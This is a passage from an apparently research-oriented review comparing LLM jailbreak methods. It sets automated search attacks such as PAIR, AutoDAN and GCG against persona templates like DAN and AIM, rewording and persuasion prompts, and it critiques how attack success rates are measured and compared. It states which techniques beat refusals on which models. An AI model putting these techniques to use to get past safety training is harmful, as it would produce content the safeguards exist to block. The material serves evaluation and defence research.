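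The same caution applies to He and colleagues' finding that algorithmic complexity does not reliably predict success. Both of the attacker models they tried were small, so their comparison does not show how PAIR would have done with a much stronger one. Counting only target calls also misses this difference, since a call counts the same whether a small model or a frontier model wrote the prompt.

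The formula has exceptions. Four early Llama models (three versions of Llama 2 and the smallest Llama 3) were much harder to attack than their exam scores predicted, and the team left them out of the median curve. They suspect that these models' safety training explains the difference, which would mean that heavy safety training can protect a model from a more capable attacker. Search also does poorly when the target is the more capable model. In the pairs where the attacker's score was furthest below the target's, success rates did not exceed 20%, although TAP held up better than the other three attacks as the gap widened.

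Panfilov and colleagues extend the curve to human attackers, whom they represent with an assumed exam score of 89.8%. They forecast that people will succeed less often as models pass that level, while automated attackers can improve along with their targets. If so, search will become more effective relative to human attackers as models improve. But the forecast depends on treating a person as an attacker with a fixed score. The team acknowledges that people carry what they learn from one request to the next, which PAIR does not do.

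### Whether search won only by trying more often

In most of these comparisons, search also had more attempts. PAIR had up to 90 in the original study and up to 50 modifications in the assessment by Chu and colleagues, while each persona prompt had one. That difference alone can produce a large gap in success rates. Even without search, a prompt that works 5% of the time would succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

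GPT-4 is the only model in the original PAIR results for which we can rule out extra attempts as the whole explanation for PAIR's lead. The ten templates averaged a 3% success rate there, so an attacker who tried all ten could have reached only about 30%, or 35% allowing for rounding, even if no two templates worked on the same request. PAIR reached 48%. On Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 100%, so trying all ten templates might have erased PAIR's lead. Even the GPT-4 comparison isn't at equal effort, because PAIR's successes there took an average of 24 calls and the templates would have used at most ten.

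AutoDAN provides a cleaner test. Liu and colleagues took the prompt the search produced for one request and tried it on the next 20 requests in the list. Used this way, the prompt is a template that takes one call per use, just like DAN.

| Target | DAN prompt | AutoDAN prompt made for a different request | AutoDAN prompt made for the same request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 34% | 81% | 98% |
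| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 79% | 98% |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | 2% | 28% | 61% |

The middle column shows that search can produce a better text than the human original, even when both get a single attempt at a new request. It also shows how much of the gain came from adapting the text to the model rather than to the request. About three-quarters of AutoDAN's improvement over DAN carried over to new requests on Vicuna, but less than half did on Llama 2. AdvBench's many near-duplicates probably inflate these shares, since some of the 20 new requests will have resembled the one used in the search.

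Extra attempts also help only if the prompt has some chance of working. Prompt Guard reduced AIM's success rate to 0%, and a filter that blocks a text once will normally block it every time, so sending AIM 50 times would have gained nothing. PAIR can make use of 50 attempts because each is a different prompt, which gives it an advantage over a fixed text.

It is less clear that the advantage comes from feedback. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attacker models and varied the judge that scored each attempt during the attack. A better judge picked out the strongest prompt more reliably, but had almost no effect on whether any of the 25 attempts succeeded. More accurate scores did not lead the attacker to write better prompts. Reading the target's responses may also have helped the attacker, but trying many varied prompts could explain much of the result. A person with a list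 of personas, or a program that rewords one persona at random, can also produce varied prompts, but none of these studies gave either of them as many attempts as PAIR.

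## The case that simple prompts do as well

Refusal training makes a model's response depend largely on a request's apparent intent, which is easy to change. A fictional setting or a plausible reason may be enough, and a person can write either in a sentence or two. PAIR needs a second model and dozens of calls to produce something similar. Its most productive instruction against Vicuna was to write role-play, and AutoDAN starts from a DAN prompt that someone else wrote. If ordinary framing already gets a model to comply, search adds little beyond extra computation.

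A theory of why jailbreaks work supports this view. In 2023, Alexander Wei and colleagues identified two weaknesses in safety training, and *Guarding the Guardrails* uses both to classify attacks. One is competing objectives, where a prompt creates a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalisation, where a request takes a form that the safety training did not cover. Both weaknesses lie in the model, so a prompt that exploits one should work whether a person wrote it quickly or a program found it after many attempts.

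The claim that simple prompts do as well can mean that one persona prompt, sent once, succeeds as often as an automated search. It can also mean that an attacker who tries every prompt in a long list will find one that works. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger.

### A long list of templates

An early comparison, *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested nine attacks and seven defences on GPT-3.5, Vicuna and Llama 2, using 60 harmful questions. It gave a list of templates far more attempts than it gave PAIR. Xu's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Demystifying LLM Attacks And Defense* (2024), gives the full results. The table leaves out one attack, which changes the model's sampling settings rather than the prompt.

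| Attack | Attempts per question | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of 77 user-written templates | 385 | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| "Jailbroken", a set of about 30 templates and encodings | 150 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTFuzz, a search that mutates templates | Up to 75 | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| PAIR | Up to 75 | 80% | 95% | 73% |
| TAP | Up to 75 | 63% | 83% | 38% |
| AutoDAN | Up to 75 | – | 70% | 13% |
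| GCG | Up to 75 (500 on Llama 2) | – | 55% | 28% |
| DeepInception, as a single template | 5 | 5% | 10% | 0% |

The paper's main finding is that white-box attacks do worse than "universal" ones. The universal group includes the search methods PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz, so this finding doesn't show that templates beat search. However, Xu and colleagues also conclude that templates were the most effective type of attack, and the two large template sets have the best scores in the table.

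The templates also had the most attempts. The team sent each one five times per question, so the large collection had at least five times as many chances as PAIR. DeepInception, the only template tested alone, had the worst results. More attempts also create more chances for a judging error. The team used a trained classifier that agreed with human labels 92% of the time. If it wrongly accepted 1% of failed responses, 385 failed attempts would produce at least one false success on 98% of questions.

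Xu also reports the share of individual attempts that succeeded, so an attack does not score higher just by making more attempts. The template collection scored 22% on GPT-3.5 and 57% on Vicuna, compared with 7% and 15% for PAIR. Both scored about 3% on Llama 2. This measure is somewhat biased against PAIR, which made fewer attempts on easy questions, so a larger share of its attempts went to hard ones. The templates were tried equally often on every question.

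The best evidence that a single persona prompt can do as well as automated search comes from the thesis's success counts for each template. AIM succeeded in 261 of 300 attempts on GPT-3.5, or 87%. PAIR succeeded on 80% of the same questions, after an average of 68 attempts per question. On Vicuna, the best template succeeded in 93% of its attempts, close to PAIR's 95%. On Llama 2, which had stronger safety training, the best template succeeded in only 32%, and AIM in five of 300. An attacker would also have to know which template to use. AIM was already famous, so it was an obvious choice for GPT-3.5, but other templates worked best on Vicuna and Llama 2.

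The Llama 2 results also depend on formatting. Chat models use special markers to show where the user's turn begins and ends. When Xu left out the closing marker, the share of template attempts that succeeded rose from 3.3% to 13.9%, and AIM's successes rose from five to 104. AIM is also in the "Jailbroken" set, where it succeeded 105 times on the same model, so the "Jailbroken" run may have lacked the marker too. If so, its perfect score on Llama 2 is not comparable with PAIR's 73%.

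The defence results resemble those of Chu and colleagues. On each of the three models, a filter called LLM Guard let through at most 17% of the successful prompts from the template collection and at least 99% of those from PAIR.

### Rewording without a scenario

Some simple attacks use no persona. Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, had the target model reword each question in milder terms until one version got an answer. The method uses no scenario or record of earlier attempts, and the target's refusals don't determine what it changes. It is closer to repeated sampling with altered wording than to PAIR.

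Takemoto compared a simple method with PAIR, hand-written jailbreaks collected online, and repeatedly asking the original question. The test used 390 questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited models from answering, and each approach had 24 or 25 attempts per question.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, plain rewording | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| ASR, PAIR | 73% | 85% | 84% |
| ASR, hand-written jailbreaks | 51% | 35% | 46% |
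| ASR, original question repeated | 34% | 47% | 56% |
| Average words added by plain rewording | 2.5 | 7.9 | 19.8 |
| Average words added by PAIR | 20.1 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

Plain rewording matched PAIR on two models and beat it by eight percentage points on the third. Its prompts were shorter on all three. In a second test, on 50 requests from the original PAIR experiments, the two methods tied on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, and rewording led 80% to 54% on GPT-3.5.

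Rewording's lead over PAIR on GPT-3.5 probably overstates its advantage. To keep the comparison fair, Takemoto used the target model as PAIR's attacker too, so GPT-3.5 was attacking itself. Chao, Robey and colleagues had found GPT-3.5 the weakest of the three attacker models they tested. Rewording also depended on which model did the writing. Its success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 81% to 65% when Gemini Pro reworded the questions instead of GPT-3.5 itself.

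Rewording can also change what the question asks. Takemoto warns that meaning drifts as the rewriting continues, and so restarted from the original question every five rounds. An answer to a softened question may be less harmful than an answer to the original, so the success rate may overstate how well the attack works.

Personas did poorly in the same table. With almost equal numbers of attempts, the hand-written jailbreaks trailed PAIR by 21 to 49 points. On GPT-4 and Gemini Pro they did worse than asking the original question repeatedly, so the jailbreak text made an answer less likely. Takemoto suggests that people had written many of these prompts for GPT-3.5. Even on that model, their success rate fell from 77% to 51% across three versions released between March and November 2023, while plain rewording stayed above 80%. Takemoto's results therefore favor a simple algorithm with plain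 text over elaborate text with no algorithm.

### Students attacking by hand

*Guarding the Guardrails* reports a competition in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva-7B, an open model trained on Italian and English, without any search program. Each student had two hours. Together they produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with an average of about three adversarial prompts per conversation. The researchers counted 185 conversations (13.6%) as successes and labelled each conversation with the techniques it used, which could be more than one.

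| Technique | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic attacks | 51 | 23.5% |
| Data poisoning (misleading the model over the conversation) | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 11.9% |
| Claimed privileges | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

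Impersonation and fiction, the students' favourite approach, succeeded more than twice as often as plain requests but only slightly more often than the overall average. DAN prompts did much better, succeeding 31.8% of the time, the highest rate for any combination once one easy task is excluded. But that rate is based on only seven successes in 22 conversations.

The 23.5% for automatic attacks supports both sides. The students had no time or computing power to run a search, so their "automatic" attacks were trigger strings that earlier researchers had found by optimisation on other models. The case for search is that these second-hand strings did better than every family of human technique, and a new search against Minerva might have done better still. The case for simple prompts is that DAN had a higher rate than the strings, and that a ready-made string, though hard to find, is as easy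 to paste in as a template.

The samples are too small to rank the two. The 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are about 14% to 37% for the automatic attacks and about 16% to 53% for DAN. Not all the tasks were harmful requests, either. In some, students had to extract a secret word or part of the system prompt, and DAN's 22 conversations include both kinds. Success on those tasks shows that a model can be persuaded to ignore an instruction, which is related to overcoming refusal training but not the same.

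### Role-play on newer models

A more recent comparison from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, covers a wider range of attacks and models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories, to eight open-weight models. They sent each request first as written and then inside known jailbreaks, with one prompt and one response each time. They implemented 12 attacks but reported results for 11 because the judge could not handle the other.

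Across all attacks and models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% for attacked ones. Role-play and template attacks had the highest average, at 35.7%, followed by attacks that wrap the request in a structured format, at 32.8%. Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the wording fell between 12.0% and 14.9%. Maple, Yucel and colleagues infer that giving the model a legitimate-seeming frame, or a format to fill in, works better than altering the surface of the request.

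The rise was largest for some of the requests that models refused most reliably. Unsafe responses rose from 1.6% to 16.7% for requests about violent crime, and from 3.7% to 17.9% for requests about indiscriminate weapons. A fixed attack sent once can therefore overcome refusals of serious requests as well as borderline ones.

But the benchmark did not compare role-play with live search, because no attack could change its prompt in response to the target during the test. Some attacks had built their prompts earlier by repeatedly querying another model, so they could succeed only if those prompts also worked on the target. The benchmark also sorts attacks by how the finished prompt works, not by who or what wrote it, so the winning category could include role-play prompts written by a program. Outsiders cannot check whether it does, because MLCommons keeps the list of attacks secret to prevent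 developers from training against it.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn that the order of the categories depends on the models tested, the requests and the judge. A weak model may respond harmlessly only because it cannot decode an encoded request. The differences between models were large. Unsafe responses rose by an average of about 21 points in the three smaller models, which implies an average change of roughly zero in the five larger ones. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to follow them, or the judge may have misread their responses.

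The judge is a serious weakness. On a set of human-labelled responses, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. Those rates cannot have held across the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses, and the reported figure was 18.7%. The judge's error rate on the main results is therefore unknown, and it may differ between attack categories.

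For most hazards, a response also counted as unsafe if it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable, even when it gave no practical help. A model playing an amoral character might produce such responses, which could account for part of role-play's lead.

### Ordinary persuasion

The simplest prompts in this debate are requests with one persuasive element added. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, 2026) tested seven principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, had described for human persuasion. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. Every request was for help making a regulated drug or chemical.

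For each principle, the team wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran each prompt 500 times for every combination of three models and six substances, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Newer models often give partial answers, so a judge model graded compliance as none, partial or full. Its grades correlated fairly strongly (about 0.73) with those of two human raters.

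| Principle | Control | With persuasion | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (an easier request first) | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof (others do the same) | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 |

Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues conclude that a malicious user doesn't need technical tools to make compliance more likely. They advise against using the results to rank the principles in general, because the effects depended heavily on how they turned each principle into a prompt.

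The matched controls make this experiment better evidence that framing causes compliance than anything in the competition or the MLCommons benchmark. It is weaker evidence that framing can replace search, partly because it used only substances on which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied in a pilot. It therefore shows that a little persuasion can change a borderline decision, but not whether persuasion can overcome a firm refusal.

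Compliance rates for the controls also ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider spread than the average effect of persuasion. The prompts differed in setting and format, so those apparently neutral choices may have affected compliance more than persuasion did.

The 16-point gain from persuasion is also modest compared with the gain from trying again. If every control conversation had the same 35.3% chance of success, sending the control prompt twice would succeed at least once 58% of the time (1 − 0.647²), a higher rate than a single attempt with persuasion. The real chances varied by model and substance, which would reduce the benefit of a second try, but a few extra attempts could still help more than a better framing.

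The effect may also be shrinking. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the group's preliminary experiment, found that the same principles raised compliance from about 33% to 72% on GPT-4o mini, an older model that does not reason before answering. One of the two requests in that study was only for an insult, so better models don't fully explain the drop from 39 points to 16. But the newer models' reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them, and the team considers reasoning models more resistant, though not consistently.

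### The text of real attempts

Creo and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks in everyday use were not especially complex, as one would expect if simple prompts do as well. They compared ordinary conversations, failed jailbreaks and successful ones, drawn from a pool of 2.2 million conversations. Their measures covered length, vocabulary, compressibility, predictability, readability, word frequencies, coherence between turns and the load a text puts on working memory.

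To express each difference they used Cliff's delta:

δ = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*)

Here *X* is the complexity score of a random text from one group and *Y* is the score of a random text from another. A delta of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and a delta of 1 means every text in the first group scores higher than every text in the second. The mean delta was 0.016 across 36 comparisons (12 measures for each of three pairs of groups). If there are no ties, a text from one group would score higher than a text from the other 50.8% of the time on average.

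The individual values were small as well, so the mean was not hiding large positive and negative values that cancel out. Only three exceeded 0.15 in absolute value, and Creo and colleagues treat anything below that as negligible. All three were differences between successful jailbreaks and ordinary conversation. Successful jailbreaks were somewhat longer (0.20), with less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and a lower score on the compression measure (−0.16). The vocabulary difference may follow from the length difference, since longer texts repeat more words.

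The study's weak point is its definition of a jailbreak, which relies on automatic toxicity scores and ignores what the user intended. By this definition, a user who asks for a crude joke and gets one has jailbroken the model. Of about 110,000 attempts, 36,288 counted as successes, but nobody knows how many of those involved a request the model would otherwise have refused. If most did not, the study mainly compared rude conversations with polite ones.

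Even with better labels, the result would apply only to the complexity of the prompt's text, because a chat log doesn't record the work that went into producing it. PAIR may use dozens of model calls to produce a short, fluent paragraph that these measures would score as ordinary prose. A long DAN prompt would score as more complex by length, although a user only has to paste it in.

The data are also observational. People whose requests are refused may write more elaborate prompts, while people with easy requests have no reason to. Elaborate prompts would then be used mostly for the hardest requests, and could fail as often as simple ones even if the elaboration helped. Testing the same request on the same model in both simple and complex wording would avoid this problem.

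Creo and colleagues also followed a large collection of conversations over time. The models' responses became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but users did not respond by writing more complex prompts. The researchers infer a practical limit on the complexity of the jailbreaks people write unaided. They leave open whether researchers could develop more sophisticated attacks that ordinary users would then copy.

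## The case that published success rates cannot be compared

Both sides rely on attack success rates, but these rates often measure different things. PAIR's rate is the share of requests for which at least one of up to 90 prompts works, while a persona prompt's rate usually comes from sending one prompt once. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many claims that one attack beats another compare different quantities or measure the same quantity badly. If they are right, most published rankings cannot show whether elaborate attacks work better than simple ones.

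### What a success rate estimates

If a new attack succeeded on 65% of requests and an older one on 40%, the new attack did better in that experiment. Researchers usually want to claim that it would also do better on requests they did not test. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures help doctors predict how future patients will fare. Doctors would not accept a comparison of two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, however many patients took part.

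An ASR likewise estimates something beyond the experiment, which the team calls the attack success probability. A threat model defines this probability by specifying which responses truly count as harmful, which requests are of interest and how common each is, and what the attacker knows and can do. An experiment can only approximate these, using a judge in place of the true success criterion and a list of perhaps 100 requests in place of the full range.

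Researchers must also choose *K*, the number of responses counted in ASR(*K*). The underlying quantity is the chance that at least one of those *K* responses truly succeeds.

The success rate of a set of templates can mean the average across templates, the rate of the best one, or the share of requests on which at least one works. If ten templates each work on a different tenth of the requests, the first two figures are 10% and the third is 100%. Researchers have called all three ASR. The narrower label "Top-1" is also ambiguous. Chu and colleagues use it for the share of requests on which at least one attempt works, while the GPTFuzz paper uses it for the success rate of the best single template.

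On this account, two ASRs are comparable if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are meaningful to compare, so that a difference between them would support the claim. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its own probability. In a medical trial, for example, comparing two-year survival with three-year survival would fail the first condition, and recording some dead patients as alive would fail the second. A larger sample fixes neither problem, because it only reduces random error, which is also large in this field. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 58%.

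### One response against the best of many

The main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which introduced Generation Exploitation. This attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target samples its response. It scored 89% against Llama 2-13B-Chat, while GCG scored 31%. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one response per request, using the last of the 500 suffixes it had produced. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the gap is weak evidence about which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have counted the best result from 392 of GCG's suffixes.

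To see how much the extra responses mattered, they repeated the experiment on the same 100 requests, drawing 49 responses to each under every setting. They also tried higher temperatures, which make responses more random. On the 13B model, the success rate with one response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose as the settings allowed more randomness.

Two imaginary models show how this can happen. A consistent model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. An erratic model complies with every request 20% of the time. With one response per request, both have a success rate of 20%. If one success in 49 responses is enough, the consistent model stays at 20% while the erratic one reaches almost 100% (1 − 0.8⁴⁹). Raising the temperature made Llama 2 more like the erratic model. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any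 one try, but more of them had some chance of succeeding. Most of the settings therefore helped only an attacker who asked many times.

The same reasoning applies to more elaborate attacks. Chu and colleagues let most iterative attacks modify a prompt up to 50 times, but their baseline was a plain question sent once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 questions, unchanged, 50 times each to Llama 2-7B-Chat at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the questions, at least one response was judged a successful jailbreak, compared with 31% in the original baseline. The best attack in Chu and colleagues' assessment, LAA, reached 88% on this model, and most of the others reached less than 60%.

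The 83% probably overstates what repetition can do. The temperature was unusually high, and the judge was a classifier from Huang's team, not the one that Chu and colleagues used. When Nguyen and colleagues applied a classifier from Huang's team to plain requests repeated 100 times, it counted 80% of the requests as successes, while an informal check by hand found about 42%. The experiment still shows that a single response is too weak a baseline for an attack that gets 50 attempts, though it doesn't establish that repetition equals the best attack.

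### Requests and judges that distort the rate

Two coherent ASRs can still be wrong, for example because the list of test questions includes harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues compared Chu's ten questions about political activities with OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven might, and answering two clearly would not. Several questions asked only whether the model was able to do something. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but a model that answers such questions may not be unsafe.

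The judge can also distort the rate. If it accepts a share TPR of the truly successful responses and a share FPR of the failed ones, then for one response per request

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success probability. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each comply half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. The expected ASRs are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge wrongly accepts more of one model's failures and misses more of the other's successes. Attacks can differ in the same way. One that confuses the target may produce irrelevant text that the judge mistakes for an answer, so using the same judge for every attack doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

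Small details of the set-up also affect the measured ASR. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable combinations of formatting, numerical precision and token filtering. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and was 47% without one. A ten-point gap between two papers may therefore be due entirely to differences in set-up.

### Why PAIR has no single success rate

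PAIR is a family of attacks, because anyone who runs it must choose the attacker model, the attacker's instructions, and the number of streams and rounds.

| Study | Target | Attacker model | Instructions | Most calls per request | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao, Robey and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | Mixtral | All three | 90 | 88% |
| Chao, Robey and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 | All three | 90 | 69% |
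| Maple and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Authority only | 3 | 69% |
| Maple and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | All three | 9 | 88% |

The figures 69% and 88% each appear twice, with different meanings. Vicuna's 88% is the share of requests for which at least one of the three instructions worked, while Mistral's 69% is the share for the best instruction alone. Comparing these two figures would make Mistral look safer, although the difference might come entirely from the instructions and the number of calls. Nguyen and colleagues got 34% on the smaller Vicuna-7B, allowing nine calls and grading answers for how specific and convincing they were.

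Maple and colleagues propose two measures to accompany the ASR of any attack with several versions. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) gives the gap between the best version and the average one, as a share of the best. Union coverage (UC) is the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR

UC = (number of requests on which at least one version succeeds) ÷ (number of requests)

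They tested nine versions of PAIR, combining each of the three instructions with one, two or three rounds.

| Target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |

A VSM of 0 would mean every version did equally well. On Mistral, the average version's attack success rate was 42.5% lower than the best version's, so the best figure overstates how well PAIR usually performs.

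Both measures depend on which versions the researchers include. Much of PAIR's VSM comes from the one- and two-round runs, which had fewer attempts. Among the three-round runs alone, VSM falls to 0.14 on Mistral and 0.11 on Qwen3, so the number of rounds mattered more than the choice of instruction. Union coverage can only rise as researchers add versions, because each one brings more attempts. Maple's team did not test whether running the best instruction three times would have raised the rate as much as using all three instructions.

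The measures are more useful for bijection learning, an attack that encodes the request. Across 36 settings on Mistral-7B, Maple and colleagues found a best ASR of 81%, a mean of 16% and a union coverage of 100%. The best setting left all 26 letters unchanged, so it encoded nothing. No setting that changed any letters exceeded 28%. Someone who saw only the 81% might wrongly attribute it to the encoding.

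The strongest argument for reporting only the best ASR is that attackers will use the best version they can find. Maple's team agrees that the best ASR is meaningful, but an attacker can also try several versions, and a developer who fixes only the requests that the best version unlocks will miss those that only other versions unlock.

### What a shared protocol could settle

In an early statement of this view, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) concluded that ASRs "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". On that view, the dispute would be almost impossible to settle. Their later paper is less sweeping, since it sets out conditions under which a comparison is sound.

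In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and ran each under its original paper's settings. The new success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average. That agreement is partly due to the method, because the team reworked attacks that scored more than ten points below the published rate but not those that scored too high. On GPT-4, PAIR scored 64% (62% in the original paper) and DeepInception scored 42% (41.6%), both with AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge. This 22-point gap is reproducible, but it is not evidence that search works better than fiction, because PAIR had many attempts and DeepInception had one.

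Changing the test protocol can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In tests on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed a rewording attack up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. The rewording attack had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for DeepInception. When they allowed each attack at most five responses, DeepInception's rate was 66% and the rewording attack's was 16%. The change also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

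Attacks may rank differently on different models even when they are tested under the same protocol. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts using the target's responses, as PAIR does, averaged a 71.5% success rate, while attacks that generate several candidates and keep the best averaged 45.0%. On the newer GPT-5.1, the first group averaged 26.8% and the second 50.9%. The limit on attempts varied between attacks, but each attack had the same limit on both models, so unequal limits alone cannot explain the reversal. However, each average covers only five or six attacks, and two variants of one attack account for most of the second group's score on GPT-5.1.

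Some mismatched comparisons are still informative. If the attack with fewer attempts does better, extra attempts cannot explain its lead. In Xu's experiments on GPT-3.5, for example, AIM did better with single attempts than PAIR did with up to 75. Comparing the same attack with and without a defense also avoids the problem. Chu and colleagues did this with Prompt Guard, which stopped AIM but had little effect on PAIR. Beyer and colleagues make a similar exception for an attack that does better on every measure, including the resources it uses.

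The view therefore supports running better experiments rather than giving up on the question. But researchers have to choose what to measure based on their purpose. A provider that suspends accounts after a few suspicious prompts will care most about success in one or two attempts. A developer looking for weaknesses to fix will care more about union coverage. Automated search could do better on one measure and a persona prompt on the other.

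Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, choose quantities whose comparison would support their claim, check that complying with each request would be harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack. Any attack that counts the best of *K* responses should also beat the plain request sent *K* times. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate, labeling single-attempt and many-attempt results clearly, and checking a sample of responses by hand. Maple and colleagues ask for the ASR of every version tested, along with VSM and union coverage, but not for tests of every possible version.

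These steps can rarely correct older results. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often defined ASR ambiguously and left its calculation out of the published code. Correcting a published rate also usually requires a record of every response. The existing logs were not detailed enough, so Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments.

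## Whether the ranking holds when attacks get equal effort

In many of the earlier comparisons, search attacks won with dozens of tries while simple prompts got one. In 2026 several teams repeated the comparison with the same limits for both, but some limited calls to the target model and others limited computation. Which type of attack wins depends on what is limited, how high the limit is, and which templates represent the simple attacks.

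### What extra tries do to a success rate

Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability *p*, and no try affects another. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *K* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(at least one success in *K* tries) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

If each try succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, 90 tries, the usual maximum for PAIR, succeed at least once about 60% of the time (1 − 0.99⁹⁰). A persona prompt that works on 40% of requests at the first try would look weaker than this attack, although a single try with it is 40 times as likely to succeed.

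The formula fails if the tries are identical, as they are when the target's randomness is off. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each plain request 500 times in this setting and saw hardly any improvement.

It also fails for a list of requests if some are harder than others. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, handle this by averaging the chance of failure over the requests:

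ASR(*K*) = 1 − average of (1 − *pᵢ*)ᴷ

Here *pᵢ* is the chance of success on request *i* in a single try. Three lists of requests can have the same average chance, 1%, and still give different results after 90 tries on each request. If every request has a 1% chance, the attack succeeds on about 60% of the list. If half the requests have a 2% chance and the rest have none, it succeeds on about 42%. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do, it succeeds on 1%. Applying the average chance to every request therefore overstates the success rate after repeated tries, unless all the requests are equally hard.

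The overstatement is large in real data. When He and colleagues tested repeated sampling on JailbreakBench, the first call succeeded on 9.2% of requests. If every request had a 9.2% chance on each call, ten calls would succeed on 62% of requests and 100 calls on almost all of them. The actual rates, averaged over five models, were 38.4% and 78.6%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how the chances vary between requests and use the result to predict success at larger budgets. Their main formula extends a rate measured at *n* tries to a larger number *N*:

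ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n* ÷ *N*)^α

The exponent α describes how quickly the share of failed requests falls with more tries, and it is small when many requests have almost no chance of succeeding. If an attack succeeds on half the requests in 100 tries and α = 0.4, the formula predicts 80% success at 1,000 tries, while the equal-chance formula predicts 99.9%. Using 100 tries per request, the team predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

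Because α differs between attacks, their ranking can change with more tries. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to a request's characters did worse than ADV-LLM, another automated attack, at one try but better by 15 tries.

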